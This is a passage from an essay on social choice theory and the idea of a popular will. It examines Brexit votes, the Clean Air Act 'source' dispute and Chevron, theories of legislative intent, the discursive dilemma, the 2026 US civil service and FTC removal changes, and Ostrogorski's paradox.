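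It therefore matters whether one line fairly describes MPs' views. List and Spiekermann, who analysed the same votes using social choice theory, found a surprising amount of agreement among MPs about how to arrange the options on a line. Giuliani needed two dimensions to describe the votes. The first ran from hard Brexit to a soft exit or second referendum and explained about 78% of the variation. The second explained another 13% and was related to support for May's agreement among MPs with quite different attitudes to the EU. That leaves a little room for a cycle.

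Pagel's *The crazy polling of Soft Brexit* reports a University College London survey from the end of March 2019 that asked more than 5,000 people to rank no deal, May's agreement, a softer Brexit and remaining. The softer Brexit beat each of the others head to head, though it only just beat remaining. Remaining beat May's agreement and no deal, and May's agreement beat no deal, so the voters' majority preferences did not cycle. The result between the softer Brexit and remaining was close enough for sampling error to matter, but reversing it would only make remaining the Condorcet winner, not create a cycle.

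The survey offers much less support for a single popular will, because the winner depends on the voting rule. Under an instant runoff, the softer Brexit is eliminated first because so few people ranked it top, and remaining narrowly beats no deal in the final round. If each round eliminates the most disliked option instead, remaining goes out first and the softer Brexit wins. A Deltapoll survey discussed by LSE (2019) in January had a different Condorcet winner, May's agreement, which beat both remaining and no deal. The two surveys offered different options at different times, so they need not contradict each other, but an official could not have drawn a stable instruction from them.

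### A vague instruction and a cyclical preference

A week before the referendum, LSE's *What do the people really want?* (2016) described how a cycle might arise. One majority might prefer a clean break to remaining, another the Norwegian model to a clean break, and a third remaining to the Norwegian model. Even without a cycle, there can be a majority for leaving and none for any particular way of leaving.

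Suppose that 48 of 100 voters want to remain. Another 27 want a soft Brexit but would rather remain than have a hard one, and 25 want a hard Brexit but would rather remain than have a soft one. If each Leave voter expects to get the kind of Brexit she wants, Leave wins the referendum by 52 to 48. But in head-to-head votes, remaining beats a soft Brexit by 73 to 27 and a hard one by 75 to 25, so the referendum has rejected the Condorcet winner. This happens because the question puts two policies under one answer. An agenda-setter can do the same by grouping the options in a vote on aircraft fleets.

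Some evidence suggests that real voters were in a similar position. The OR Society's *OR funded study challenges Brexit assumptions about leaver and remainer attitudes* reports that "Brexit" meant at least three things to different groups of supporters, and that 24% of Leave voters would have preferred remaining to some of the ways of leaving. If 4% of Leave voters had switched to Remain and nobody had switched the other way, Remain would have won in 2016. But voters' views may have changed between the referendum and the survey, and the softer Brexit narrowly won in Pagel's data, which suggests that at least one way of leaving could have beaten remaining in 2019.

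When voters' instruction is only vague, the government can ask them a more specific question, which can produce an answer that a majority prefers to every alternative. More detail doesn't help if majority preferences form a cycle, because every option loses to another. Whoever sets the specific question must still choose it carefully. Sayer notes that a referendum on no deal, May's agreement and remaining would split the Leave vote if people could mark only one option.

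Voters may also have no view for government to carry out. Hobolt and Leeper (2017), in *The British are indifferent about many aspects of Brexit*, asked people to evaluate whole packages of negotiated terms. They found that the public was largely indifferent about many of the terms, although Leave and Remain voters disagreed strongly about several. Where people are indifferent, officials can choose terms without frustrating the popular will, but they aren't carrying it out either. The public may well have had a preference about the overall relationship with the EU, however. RAND's *What sort of Brexit do the British people want?*, a 2018 study of 916 people, found that the most preferred option resembled Norway's relationship, which May had ruled out.

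### Did the referendum give an instruction?

The political theorist Albert Weale wrote *The Will of the People: A Modern Myth* (2018) after a dispute over who could start the process of leaving. In November 2016 the High Court ruled that the government needed Parliament's approval, and the *Daily Mail* called the judges enemies of the people. May had already accused those who wanted Parliament to decide of trying to subvert democracy. According to Weale, she equated both the will of the people and government policy with the referendum result, and therefore with each other. By that reasoning, Parliament becomes an enemy of democracy if it disagrees with the government.

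Weale argues more broadly that when there are more than two options, there is often no clear answer to what a majority favours. Because the government has to interpret the result, talk of the people's will gives the executive more power. He objects to May's reasoning because a policy of leaving the customs union does not follow from a vote to leave the EU. This objection doesn't depend on cycles, and it applies even if there was a popular will to leave.

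The best reply is that the referendum settled whether to leave, and the terms were properly a matter for elected politicians. A couple can decide to move before they have found a new house. Voters could not have chosen the terms in 2016 because the government had yet to negotiate them with 27 other countries. On this view, the instruction to leave was definite, and any form of Brexit would have obeyed it. Ninety-four MPs, mostly Conservatives, signed a motion in March 2019 to respect the referendum result, though the Speaker did not select it for a vote.

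This is a good reason to think that the government had authority to negotiate. It also means that the government could not attribute its terms to the voters, and that some hard-line supporters were unfair to call a softer Brexit a betrayal of those voters. It is less clear what should happen if the terms turn out badly. A couple who view every house they can afford and like none as much as their own will probably stay. In *If you believe Brexit is a mistake, you have a democratic duty*, Weale (2017) argues that people who think the result a profound mistake have no duty to implement it. In a later article, Weale adds that Parliament delegated the decision to the people in 2015 but could not prevent a later Parliament from revising it. Someone who defends implementing the result can accept this as constitutionally correct and still think that Parliament should keep its promise, especially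 to people who voted because they believed it.

### What a compliant civil service would have done

| Date | What a compliant civil service would have carried out | Whose choice it was |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Preparations to leave, in no particular way | The voters', once ministers accepted the result |
| January 2017 | Negotiations to leave the single market and customs union | The prime minister's |
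| 13 March 2019 | Departure without an agreement on 29 March, unless somebody changed the date | Nobody's preferred policy, but the legal default |
| 1 April 2019 | Departure without an agreement on 12 April, with the same proviso | Still the default, after May and the EU had agreed a short delay |
| January 2020 | Departure under a revised agreement | The next prime minister's, with the approval of a new House of Commons |

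The strangest instruction on the list is the default in March 2019, which was to leave without an agreement. In 2017 Parliament had authorised May to give the EU formal notice, which started a two-year countdown. Few MPs who voted for notice were choosing this outcome, yet a perfectly obedient civil service would have carried it out if nobody had intervened, despite a majority against it. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) compared the possibility to an election won by someone who had not stood. If Tyson's cycle existed, leaving without an agreement would have had a realistic chance only as the default, because the House could have kept rejecting everything else until time ran out.

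On 1 April the customs union motion would have passed if two opponents had changed their votes. Clarke's original motion of 27 March, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *EU Withdrawal and Future Relationship Votes* (2019), would have instructed the government to include a customs union in any agreement. But indicative votes did not bind ministers, and civil servants worked for ministers. If the Commons had passed such a motion and May had refused to act on it, a compliant civil service would have obeyed her, while one that answered to the Commons would have started work on a customs union. Either could have complied perfectly, so compliance alone cannot settle whether the civil service ought to answer to ministers or to the Commons.

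May resigned after these defeats, and Conservative Party members chose Boris Johnson to replace her. According to the UCL Europe Blog, the members' power to choose the leader was perhaps the main reason for a harder Brexit than the public wanted. Quinn, Allen and Bartle (2024), in *Why Was There a Hard Brexit?*, find that the final agreement was closer to the preferences of 28 Eurosceptic Conservative MPs than to those of any other party or faction in the 2017–2019 Parliament, even though most MPs in that Parliament opposed a hard Brexit. They attribute this to two-party government, in which a prime minister looks for a majority among her own MPs, so an organised faction can demand large concessions in return for its votes.

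Johnson's agreement had a better claim to authority than its origins suggest. He campaigned on it in December 2019, when voters could have removed him, and they gave him a large majority. For a liberal in Riker's sense, that result is enough to justify civil servants in carrying out the agreement. A customs union would have had equal authority if another prime minister had negotiated one and won an election.

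## Whether a legislature has an intention: the Clean Air Act and the word "source"

British civil servants could ask ministers what kind of Brexit to prepare for, but officials who apply a statute often have to work out, long after the vote, what several hundred legislators wanted, and those legislators may have wanted different things. In 1977 Congress passed a long and technical set of amendments to the Clean Air Act. Over the next four years the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) interpreted the word "source" in the amendments in two opposite ways, and each time it claimed to be carrying out the Act.

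The dispute led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chevron U. S. A. Inc. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1984). In *Justifying the Administrative State -- and Congress*, Dorf calls it the one case students remember from their administrative law courses.

### A plant or a furnace

In 1970 Congress told the EPA to set national air quality standards, but many industrial areas still did not meet them when the deadline passed in 1975. Both chambers passed bills to deal with these areas in 1976, but the Senate rejected the compromise between the two bills. The 1977 amendments made states with these areas require a permit from anyone who wanted to build or modify a "major stationary source" of pollution there. Permits were hard to get, partly because a new source had to match the lowest emission rate achievable for its type.

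Suppose a steelworks shuts down a furnace that emits 200 tons of a pollutant a year and installs one that emits 150. Under the amendments, a source was major if it emitted at least 100 tons a year. If each furnace is a source, the new one is major and needs a permit. If the whole steelworks is the source, its emissions have fallen by 50 tons and the company needs no permit. Officials called this plantwide reading the "bubble concept", because it treats a plant as though one bubble enclosed all its chimneys.

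The Act defined a stationary source as "any building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits pollution, but only for a different programme. "Building" could mean one part of a plant, while "facility" could easily mean all of it. The committee reports and debates gave little more guidance. The House committee wanted to allow reasonable economic growth while making progress towards clean air. Senator Edmund Muskie told his colleagues that a new source had to meet the strict emission rate even if it replaced an older facility and reduced pollution overall. His remark does not settle whether a new furnace in an old steelworks is a new source, although it sounds like a rejection of the bubble.

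The EPA changed its position twice, first under President Carter and then under President Reagan, although a common summary of the case includes only the second change. In 1979 the agency proposed to let states use the bubble if they had a complete plan for meeting the standards. In August 1980, still under Carter, it adopted the narrow reading instead, requiring a permit whenever a change significantly increased emissions from a plant or from any one of its components. It relied heavily on two recent decisions by a federal appeals court, which had approved the bubble in programmes that maintain air quality but not in programmes that improve it. Reagan took office in January 1981 and his administration began a review of regulation. By October the EPA had adopted the plantwide reading, arguing that the narrow one discouraged companies from replacing old, dirty equipment.

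Environmental groups sued, and the appeals court struck down the new rule. The court admitted that the legislative history was "at best contradictory", but reasoned that the permit programme existed to improve the air. In June 1984 the Supreme Court reversed, 6–0. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Congress had no specific intention about the bubble, and that courts should therefore accept any reasonable reading the agency chose. Dorf remarks that the new rule followed a change of administration in 1981, not a change in the science.

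So an EPA that complied perfectly with the statute could have enforced either rule. If it also followed the President wherever the statute did not specify a rule, it would have enforced the bubble from 1981, and his administration would have made the choice.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*'s rule of deference. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that even an impenetrable statute has a single best meaning. The ruling does not settle whether Congress had an intention, because a judge can find the best reading of "source" from its context and ordinary usage even if no member of Congress thought about bubbles.

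Judges also still argue about intention. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. Postell explains in *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* that Justice Amy Coney Barrett's version of the doctrine rests on a claim that Congress does not intend to hide such large delegations of power.

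### Why Congress might leave a word undefined

Stevens suggested three explanations for Congress's silence. Congress may have wanted the agency's experts to decide, it may never have considered the question, or it may have been "unable to forge a coalition" for either reading, and each side took its chances with the agency. He added that for judicial purposes it did not matter which was true.

Why Congress left "source" undefined matters a good deal for the transmission-belt ideal. An official who uses her own judgement is obeying an instruction if Congress wanted the experts to decide, but she has no instruction to obey if Congress never considered the question. The failed coalition is a more interesting case, because the members may have had firm and consistent views. For example, a hypothetical legislature of 100 members might choose among a bill that counts each device as a source, a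 bill that counts the whole plant, a bill that leaves the word undefined, and no bill.

| Members | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Device | Undefined | No bill | Plant |
| 35 | Plant | Undefined | No bill | Device |
| 20 | No bill | Undefined | Plant | Device |

Neither precise bill can pass, because members prefer no bill to the device definition by 55 to 45 and to the plant definition by 65 to 35. The undefined bill beats no bill by 80 to 20 and also beats both precise bills, so it is a Condorcet winner, and its passage cannot be blamed on the leadership manipulating the agenda. But the agency has to enforce one of the two definitions, and a majority of the legislature would rather have had no bill than either one. The agency therefore cannot claim that a majority wanted the rule it enforces, though the members who voted for the vague wording accepted this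 risk and cannot call the agency disobedient.

Schwartz, Spiller and Urbiztondo note in *A Positive Theory of Legislative Intent* (1994) that agreement in Congress becomes more precarious as a bill becomes more specific, which makes this explanation plausible in general. But the Supreme Court found no sign that anyone in Congress had fought over the bubble in 1977, which fits an oversight better than a failure to agree.

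### "They", not "it"

Kenneth Shepsle, who had earlier explained how legislative rules can produce stability, made the general case against legislative intention in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992). He called legislative intent an oxymoron. Individual members of Congress have intentions, but these differ, and he thought it a mistake to treat Congress as if it had a mind of its own. He also argued from social choice theory that if majorities could have passed several different statutes, the one they enacted reflects the agenda as well as the members' preferences. If Condorcet's three voters were the legislature and passed C, a judge might infer that the legislature preferred C to B, when in fact a majority preferred B to C.

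Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal judge, had reached a similar conclusion in 1983. In a passage that Schwartz and colleagues quote, he wrote that because of agenda control, even a court that knew every legislator's complete preferences could not say what the legislature would have done with a proposal it never considered.

Suppose the hypothetical legislature has passed the bill with "source" undefined, and a judge who knows the whole table asks which definition the members would have chosen. They prefer the plant definition to the device definition by 55 to 45, so she reads "source" to mean the plant. But if the members had voted sincerely on that question first, they would have written the plant definition into the bill and then defeated the bill by 65 to 35, so the judge would be interpreting the statute by a vote that would have prevented its passage.

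Schwartz and colleagues reply that Easterbrook had the effect of agenda control backwards. If one person or a small group controls the agenda, an observer needs to predict only what they will do, which is easier than predicting what a whole legislature will do. That is a good answer to the claim that outcomes are unpredictable, but the observer is still predicting the agenda-setter's choice.

Shepsle's argument is also weaker where majority preferences are stable, as Grofman expects they usually are. But stability is not enough to fill a gap, since the hypothetical legislature has a stable preference for a bill that does not answer the question.

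A more constructive theory treats a statute as a bargain. In *Legislative Intent* (1994), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, writing as McNollgast, compare legislation to a contract whose parties cannot foresee every problem. On their account, the intention behind a statute is the agreement its enacting coalition made. The important parties include members whose consent was hard to do without, such as a subcommittee chair who could stop the bill. Politicians may misrepresent the agreement afterwards, so judges should rely on statements that required some sacrifice from the speaker, or for which colleagues could punish a lie, and disregard the rest.

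McNollgast test this on two court decisions from the early 1970s. The first applied the National Environmental Policy Act to the Atomic Energy Commission. The second held that the Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to prevent significant deterioration of air that was still pristine. Environmentalists won both cases, but McNollgast conclude that reliable evidence from pivotal members supported only the first decision, while the second relied mainly on cheap talk. This difference in support suggests that not all claims about legislative intention are meaningless.

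Reading a statute as a bargain makes faithful execution possible where the coalition reached an agreement and left good evidence of it. It does much less to show that the statute expresses the popular will, because a bargain favours whoever could block the bill, and that may be a subcommittee chair elected by a single district. It also helps little where the parties never discussed the question. A court can fill a gap in a contract by asking what the parties would have agreed to, but Easterbrook's objection applies again when the parties are a legislature.

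### Judges in place of legislators

Some years before McNollgast's article, Weingast and Riker had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their 1988 article in the *Virginia Law Review* concerned courts' deference to legislatures in constitutional review, not deference to agencies. As Law & Liberty's *Does "Social Choice" Theory Support Heightened Judicial Review?* summarises it, they argued that judges should scrutinise legislation more closely because agenda control can make a law reflect one person's preferences instead of the majority's.

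Law & Liberty objects that stability has little to do with whether a law is constitutional. In the Alabama legislature of the 1930s, the majority for racially oppressive laws was so solid that no agenda could have changed the result, but the laws were still unconstitutional. An unstable majority can also pass a constitutional law. Instability is neither good nor bad in itself, because it allows a new coalition to repeal good and bad laws alike.

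*Public Choice Defended*, Levmore's review of Mackie's book, makes a related point. The result of a democratic vote may be partly arbitrary, but it is always one that some majority would support, whereas a dictator will almost certainly impose rules that no majority wants. This is a strong argument for preferring legislatures to dictators, but majority support is a fairly undemanding standard for laws. The expensive flood-defence contract won a majority in its final vote, although everyone preferred the same plan with the cheaper contractor.

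Riker and Weingast's remedy also transfers power from one voting body to another, and the majority preferences of nine justices can be cyclical too. Legal scholars studying courts with several judges found a different problem that can arise even when there are only two possible decisions and therefore no cycle.

### Majorities for the reasons but not for the result

Suppose three legislators are considering whether to ban a chemical. They agree that they should ban it if and only if it is hazardous and hazardous substances must be banned. Each has a view on both questions and draws the conclusion that follows from those views.

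| | P: the substance is hazardous | Q: hazardous substances must be banned | R: ban it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legislator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Legislator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every legislator is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for the ban and a majority rejects the ban. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this pattern the discursive dilemma. In a more extreme example of theirs, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different condition, so two of the three accept each condition but nobody favours the purchase.

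The dilemma is a problem for anyone who looks for a legislature's will in its statutes. Suppose legislators 1 and 3 pass a law that requires officials to ban hazardous substances. Later, legislators 1 and 2 vote to add a chemical to the list of hazards. Officials who follow the law ban it, although two of the three legislators oppose the ban. If the legislature had voted only on whether to ban the chemical, officials would have left it on sale. Legislator 2 could prevent the ban by voting against the listing, but she would have to deny her own belief that the chemical is hazardous.

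The appeals court's reasoning about the Clean Air Act faces the same difficulty. The judges inferred from the purpose of improving the air that the EPA could not use the bubble. Even if a majority in Congress endorsed that purpose, a different majority may have endorsed economic growth, and most members may have opposed the judges' narrow definition of "source".

### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule does not remove the problem. Their theorem concerns a group of two or more people who judge at least two unrelated propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its denial. Each member's judgements are complete, so she accepts each proposition or its denial. They are consistent, so she never accepts both. They are also deductively closed, which means that she accepts whatever follows logically from her other judgements. No rule can guarantee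 that the group's judgements have these three properties and also meet three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such individual judgements.
- Anonymity: swapping members' judgements around does not change the result, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

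For the proof, let the three legislators judge P, Q and "P and Q", with the last replacing R. Two accept P, two accept Q, and two deny "P and Q". Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three of these judgements or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, although it has not accepted P.

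We can build a larger odd-numbered group by adding pairs of members, one who accepts both P and Q and one who accepts neither, so that the three judgements still have equal support. If the number of members is even, the group can split equally over "P and Q", and the rule must then accept both that proposition and its denial, or accept neither.

The result resembles Arrow's theorem but concerns judgements on connected questions rather than rankings of options. List and Pettit acknowledge that systematicity is a demanding condition. A legislature might reasonably treat a finding of fact differently from a decision to ban something, and List and Pettit's account of how real groups stay coherent depends partly on such differences.

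A group can, for example, vote on the reasons and let the conclusion follow. The three legislators would then ban the chemical. This gives officials consistent instructions, but somebody has to decide which propositions count as reasons. Legislator 2 could say that since most of them oppose the ban, they should reconsider the general rule. Choosing the questions is therefore a form of agenda control, and the same legislature may produce different laws depending on whether the drafter writes "ban all hazardous substances" or a list of banned chemicals.

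A group can also appoint somebody to settle conflicts, as companies do with their directors, or it can require more than a bare majority. A group deciding k propositions avoids contradiction if it accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. Three legislators deciding three propositions would need unanimity, and they don't have it on any of the three. The legislature then avoids contradicting itself only by having no view, which gives little help to an official who must either allow the chemical or ban it.

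The most promising defence of a popular will relies on agreement about the structure of a dispute. List and Pettit describe an odd-numbered group whose members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The majority's judgements are then those of the person in the middle, and they are consistent because hers are, much as single-peaked preferences prevent cycles. Nobody has to manipulate the procedure, and the majority's support for the reasons matches its view of the result. But whether a legislature's members can be lined up this way on a given question is an empirical matter, and a legislature that never debated the bubble provides no evidence that its members could be.

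### A plan, a decision or only a text

In *The Nature of Legislative Intent* (2012), Richard Ekins rejects the assumption that a legislature's intention must be some sum of its members' private intentions. On his view, legislators act together on a shared plan. The bill sets out a proposal open to all of them, and they accept that a majority vote will make it the act of the whole body. A member who votes against the bill still takes part in this joint activity, as a musician who wanted a different programme can still play the one the orchestra chose.

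This is a good reply to Shepsle. Someone who chooses a restaurant because a friend happened to suggest it first still intends to eat there. Similarly, a legislature that would have passed something else under a different agenda can intend to enact the statute it passed. The reply also works for the three legislators, whose shared plan can be to ban whatever is on the official list, even if most of them dislike one of the consequences.

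Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees with Ekins that the difficulty of adding up members' intentions is the wrong reason to deny that Congress has an intention. But he thinks legislative intent is a fiction, because Congress lacks the structure of delegation that lets a corporation have intentions. A company can authorise its directors to form plans on its behalf, and its other members then treat those plans as the company's. It is less clear that a member of Congress who votes for a long bill has authorised Muskie, or anyone else, to decide what its words mean. Ekins's account therefore seems stronger when it appeals to the proposal members had in front of them than when it appeals to what a few leaders understood by it.

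Victoria Nourse tries to avoid the problem of group minds. In *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, she dismisses the usual objection as "cheap intent skepticism". She argues that groups such as Congress plainly make decisions, and that looking for their intention means looking for what those decisions mean in their legislative context. On this view, the relevant evidence would be the words Congress adopted and the sequence of decisions that led to them, rather than what each of its 535 members thought about bubbles.

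Textualists are willing to do without intention. Lawrence Solan notes that lawyers still quote Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1899 remark that "we ask only what the statute means", not what the legislature meant. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, points out that legal realists, pragmatists, followers of Ronald Dworkin and many judges who interpret statutes by their purposes also deny that Congress has a subjective intention about the hard questions that reach court. Textualists and their opponents disagree about which method of interpretation best respects the legislature's authority. Textualists stress the exact wording because it may record a compromise, while their opponents give more weight to the policy the law was meant to serve.

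All of these approaches can explain what it means to execute a clear statute faithfully. If Congress had written "each furnace", an official who required permits only for whole plants would be disobeying the law, whatever the members privately wanted and whoever set the agenda. The approaches differ when a statute is unclear. Ekins and Nourse can ask an official to interpret the plan or decision as a whole. A strict textualist may hold that an unclear statute does not apply, so the steelworks would probably need no permit for its new furnace. That rule is easy for a compliant executor to follow, but it favours the plantwide reading even though Congress never voted for it.

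None of them establishes a popular will behind the statute. Ekins comes closest because he gives the legislature a real intention, but the procedure for adopting bills creates that intention, and a popular will would have to exist without the procedure. If Condorcet's three voters were legislators, each possible agenda would produce a different genuine plan, and a faithful official would carry out whichever one the chair had arranged. She can still justifiably obey it, because obedience keeps the law predictable and citizens can still remove the legislators who passed it.

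Even removal works less well when the plan is vague. Dorf observes that candidates cannot distinguish themselves by supporting a law that balances conservation against cost if all their rivals would vote for it too. Stevens looked instead to the President's accountability. He wrote that agencies do not answer directly to the people but the President does, so an agency may properly rely on the current administration's views when Congress has left it a choice. That might well reassure citizens who voted for Reagan, but Dorf doubts that it gives those who voted against Reagan much reason to trust the EPA's decision.

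## The president as carrier of the popular will: the American changes of 2026

Justice Stevens let agencies follow the current administration's views where Congress had left them a choice, because the president answers to the people. Supporters gave a similar reason for two changes in 2026 that greatly increased the president's control over officials. In February the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for the federal civil service, allowed the government to make many career officials removable without cause. In June the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the members of a major regulatory agency from dismissal. The appeal to democracy in these cases can mean two things, and social choice theory weakens only one of them.

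### Eight thousand officials

Agencies can dismiss most of the roughly two million federal employees only for reasons such as misconduct or poor performance, and the employees can appeal. The Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), a rule that took effect on 9 March, created an exception called Schedule Policy/Career for career officials who influence policy. Agencies must still hire these officials on a non-partisan basis, but can dismiss them at will and without a right of appeal. The office wanted agencies to be able to quickly remove officials who performed badly, misbehaved or obstructed democracy by "intentionally subverting Presidential directives".

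The rule left the president to decide which positions to move into the new category. On 3 June President Trump signed an order moving about 8,000, far fewer than the 50,000 OPM had estimated. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*, 97% of these positions are at or above the top grade of the ordinary pay scale, and their holders include people who write regulations and lawyers who help set agency policy. The president could already dismiss about 4,000 political appointees at will, so the order roughly tripled the number of at-will jobs. WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026) reports that the administration has not ruled out a further expansion.

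*I am a Stalwart, and I want my reward*, by OPM's director, Scott Kupor (2026), takes its title from the disappointed office-seeker who shot President Garfield in 1881. The murder led to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which began to replace patronage with hiring on merit. Kupor approves of that reform but thinks later job protections went too far. He writes that unelected civil servants "may subvert the will of the people" by pursuing their own policies and resisting the president's. He notes that the government dismissed only about 3,000 established employees for performance or misconduct in the 2023 fiscal year. That is some evidence that dismissal is difficult, but very little evidence of resistance, since the number would also be low if few officials deserved to lose their jobs. Kupor mentions "many clear examples" of officials obstructing a president's policies but describes none.

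He is right that the Pendleton Act left officials removable more or less at will. Congress added the protections later, mainly in statutes of 1912, 1944 and 1978. This is awkward for an argument about the will of the people, because if statutes carry the popular will to officials, so do the statutes that protect officials' jobs.

Kupor answers that Congress also let the president exempt jobs of a "policy-determining" or "policy-making" character. In Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), two organisations argue that Congress meant this exemption for political appointees and never for career staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has not defined these terms further and that the administration reads them more broadly than its predecessors did. The administration's reading covers some people who only circulate draft regulations.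 Both sides therefore claim to be obeying Congress, as both sides did in the dispute over the word "source".

The litigation is unfinished. Those two organisations are suing in Washington, in a case described in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. In August 2026 the government asked the court to dismiss the case, and by mid-November the court had granted the plaintiffs no relief. A court in Maryland had also granted no relief by mid-October in a second case, described in the Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump*. Neither case had stopped the rule from operating. A union of Treasury employees has also sued.

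### The Slaughter decision

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces about 80 statutes on competition, consumer protection and other commercial matters. Five commissioners run it, each serving a seven-year term. Congress allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

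Slaughter won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court reversed in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), holding six to three that the restriction on removal violated the separation of powers. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the majority opinion, and Justice Thomas joined all but one part. Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. The majority also overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that courts had at first applied the 1935 decision broadly to protect the members of other boards.

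Roberts's argument is mostly constitutional. The Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who cannot exercise it alone, so other officers exercise it for him. If he could not remove them, he would not control the power he is responsible for. Slaughter had proposed letting Congress restrict removal when it was reasonable to do so. Roberts replied that on this view Congress could take over the EPA and most of the Justice Department.

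The democratic part of the argument comes from two of the Constitution's early defenders. Alexander Hamilton thought that with a single executive, citizens would know whom to blame. James Madison told the first Congress that officers of every rank should depend on the president, and the president on the community. The Court's official summary ends with the same idea, that only removable officers can remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people".

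The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, might be an exception to this idea because it resembles the early national banks. In a separate ruling that day, it held that the administration should have let a Federal Reserve official argue her case before firing her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Voters care about interest rates at least as much as about mergers, so any good reason to treat the Federal Reserve differently must come from history or economics, not from accountability to the people.

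*Slaughter* concerned commissioners, not ordinary civil servants. But Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the ruling's language was exceptionally broad and could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees, although other precedents protect them. If later courts read it that way, Congress could not undo Schedule Policy/Career by statute.

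### Two defences in one sentence

Kupor writes that the people elect the president "based on a proposed agenda", and adds in brackets that he is accountable to them through elections. These are two different defences of presidential control. According to the first, the claim of a mandate, voters chose a set of policies, the president passes these on to officials, and an official who resists is obstructing what the people asked for. The second requires only that voters can dismiss the president and that the president can dismiss officials. It resembles Riker's liberalism, with the president's power to dismiss officials added.

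OPM relies heavily on the mandate. The historical discussion in its rule begins by describing the president's task as implementing "an agenda endorsed by the American people". Kupor goes further, describing the newly removable officials as accountable to the will of the American people, as enforced through the president's policies. On this description, the president's policies cannot depart from what the people want. Theresa May similarly treated the referendum result and her own policy as the same thing.

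Madison's chain, which both OPM and the Court cite, fits the second defence better. Each person in it depends on someone who can dismiss her, which gives her a reason to take care regardless of what that person wants.

### Ostrogorski's paradox

Suppose five voters care equally about taxes, health care and energy, and the candidates of two parties, X and Y, disagree on all three. Each voter supports the candidate she agrees with on more issues.

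| | Taxes | Health care | Energy | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Voter 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| Voter 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Voter 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 |

A party's candidate can win the presidency even when a majority of voters prefers the other party's position on every issue. Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described this pattern in 1976 and named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, a Russian critic of political parties who thought it was a mistake to make voters choose many policies at once.

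Suppose the new president orders officials to carry out X's tax policy because the people endorsed it. Three of the five people disagree with that policy. No one manipulated the election or voted insincerely, and with only two candidates, the voting rule isn't the cause either.

A defender of the mandate can correctly reply that voters chose a whole programme, and that three of the five prefer X's programme to Y's. But other programmes are possible. Each can be written as three letters, in the order of the columns, and we assume that voters prefer whichever programme matches more of their views. XXY beats XXX with the votes of 1, 4 and 5. XYY then beats XXY with the votes of 2, 4 and 5, and YYY beats XYY with the votes of 3, 4 and 5. But XXX beats YYY with the votes of 1, 2 and 3. A majority therefore supports each change towards the majority's view of a single issue, but a majority also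 prefers the original programme to the result of all three changes.

This is a majority cycle, and none of the eight possible programmes is a Condorcet winner. Any programme that includes an X position loses to the same programme with that position changed to Y, so only YYY could be a Condorcet winner, but it loses to XXX. The cycle didn't show in the election because voters were offered only two of the eight programmes. If the popular will has to be a programme that a majority prefers to each alternative, these voters have none, and the winner can't have a mandate to carry it out.

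The example depends on how much voters care about each issue. If voter 3 cared more about taxes than about the other two issues combined, she would vote for Y, and Y would win. The paradox is also unlikely if nearly every voter agrees with one party or the other about everything, as strong partisans often do. There is also a limit to how much opinion can be against the winner. A winner needs more than half the voters, each of whom agrees with her on more than half the issues, so her positions must attract more than a quarter of all the individual opinions. A party therefore cannot lose if an average of three-quarters of voters take its side across the issues. Below that average it can lose, and in a large electorate with many issues, a president could win with nearly three-quarters of the voters against her on every issue.

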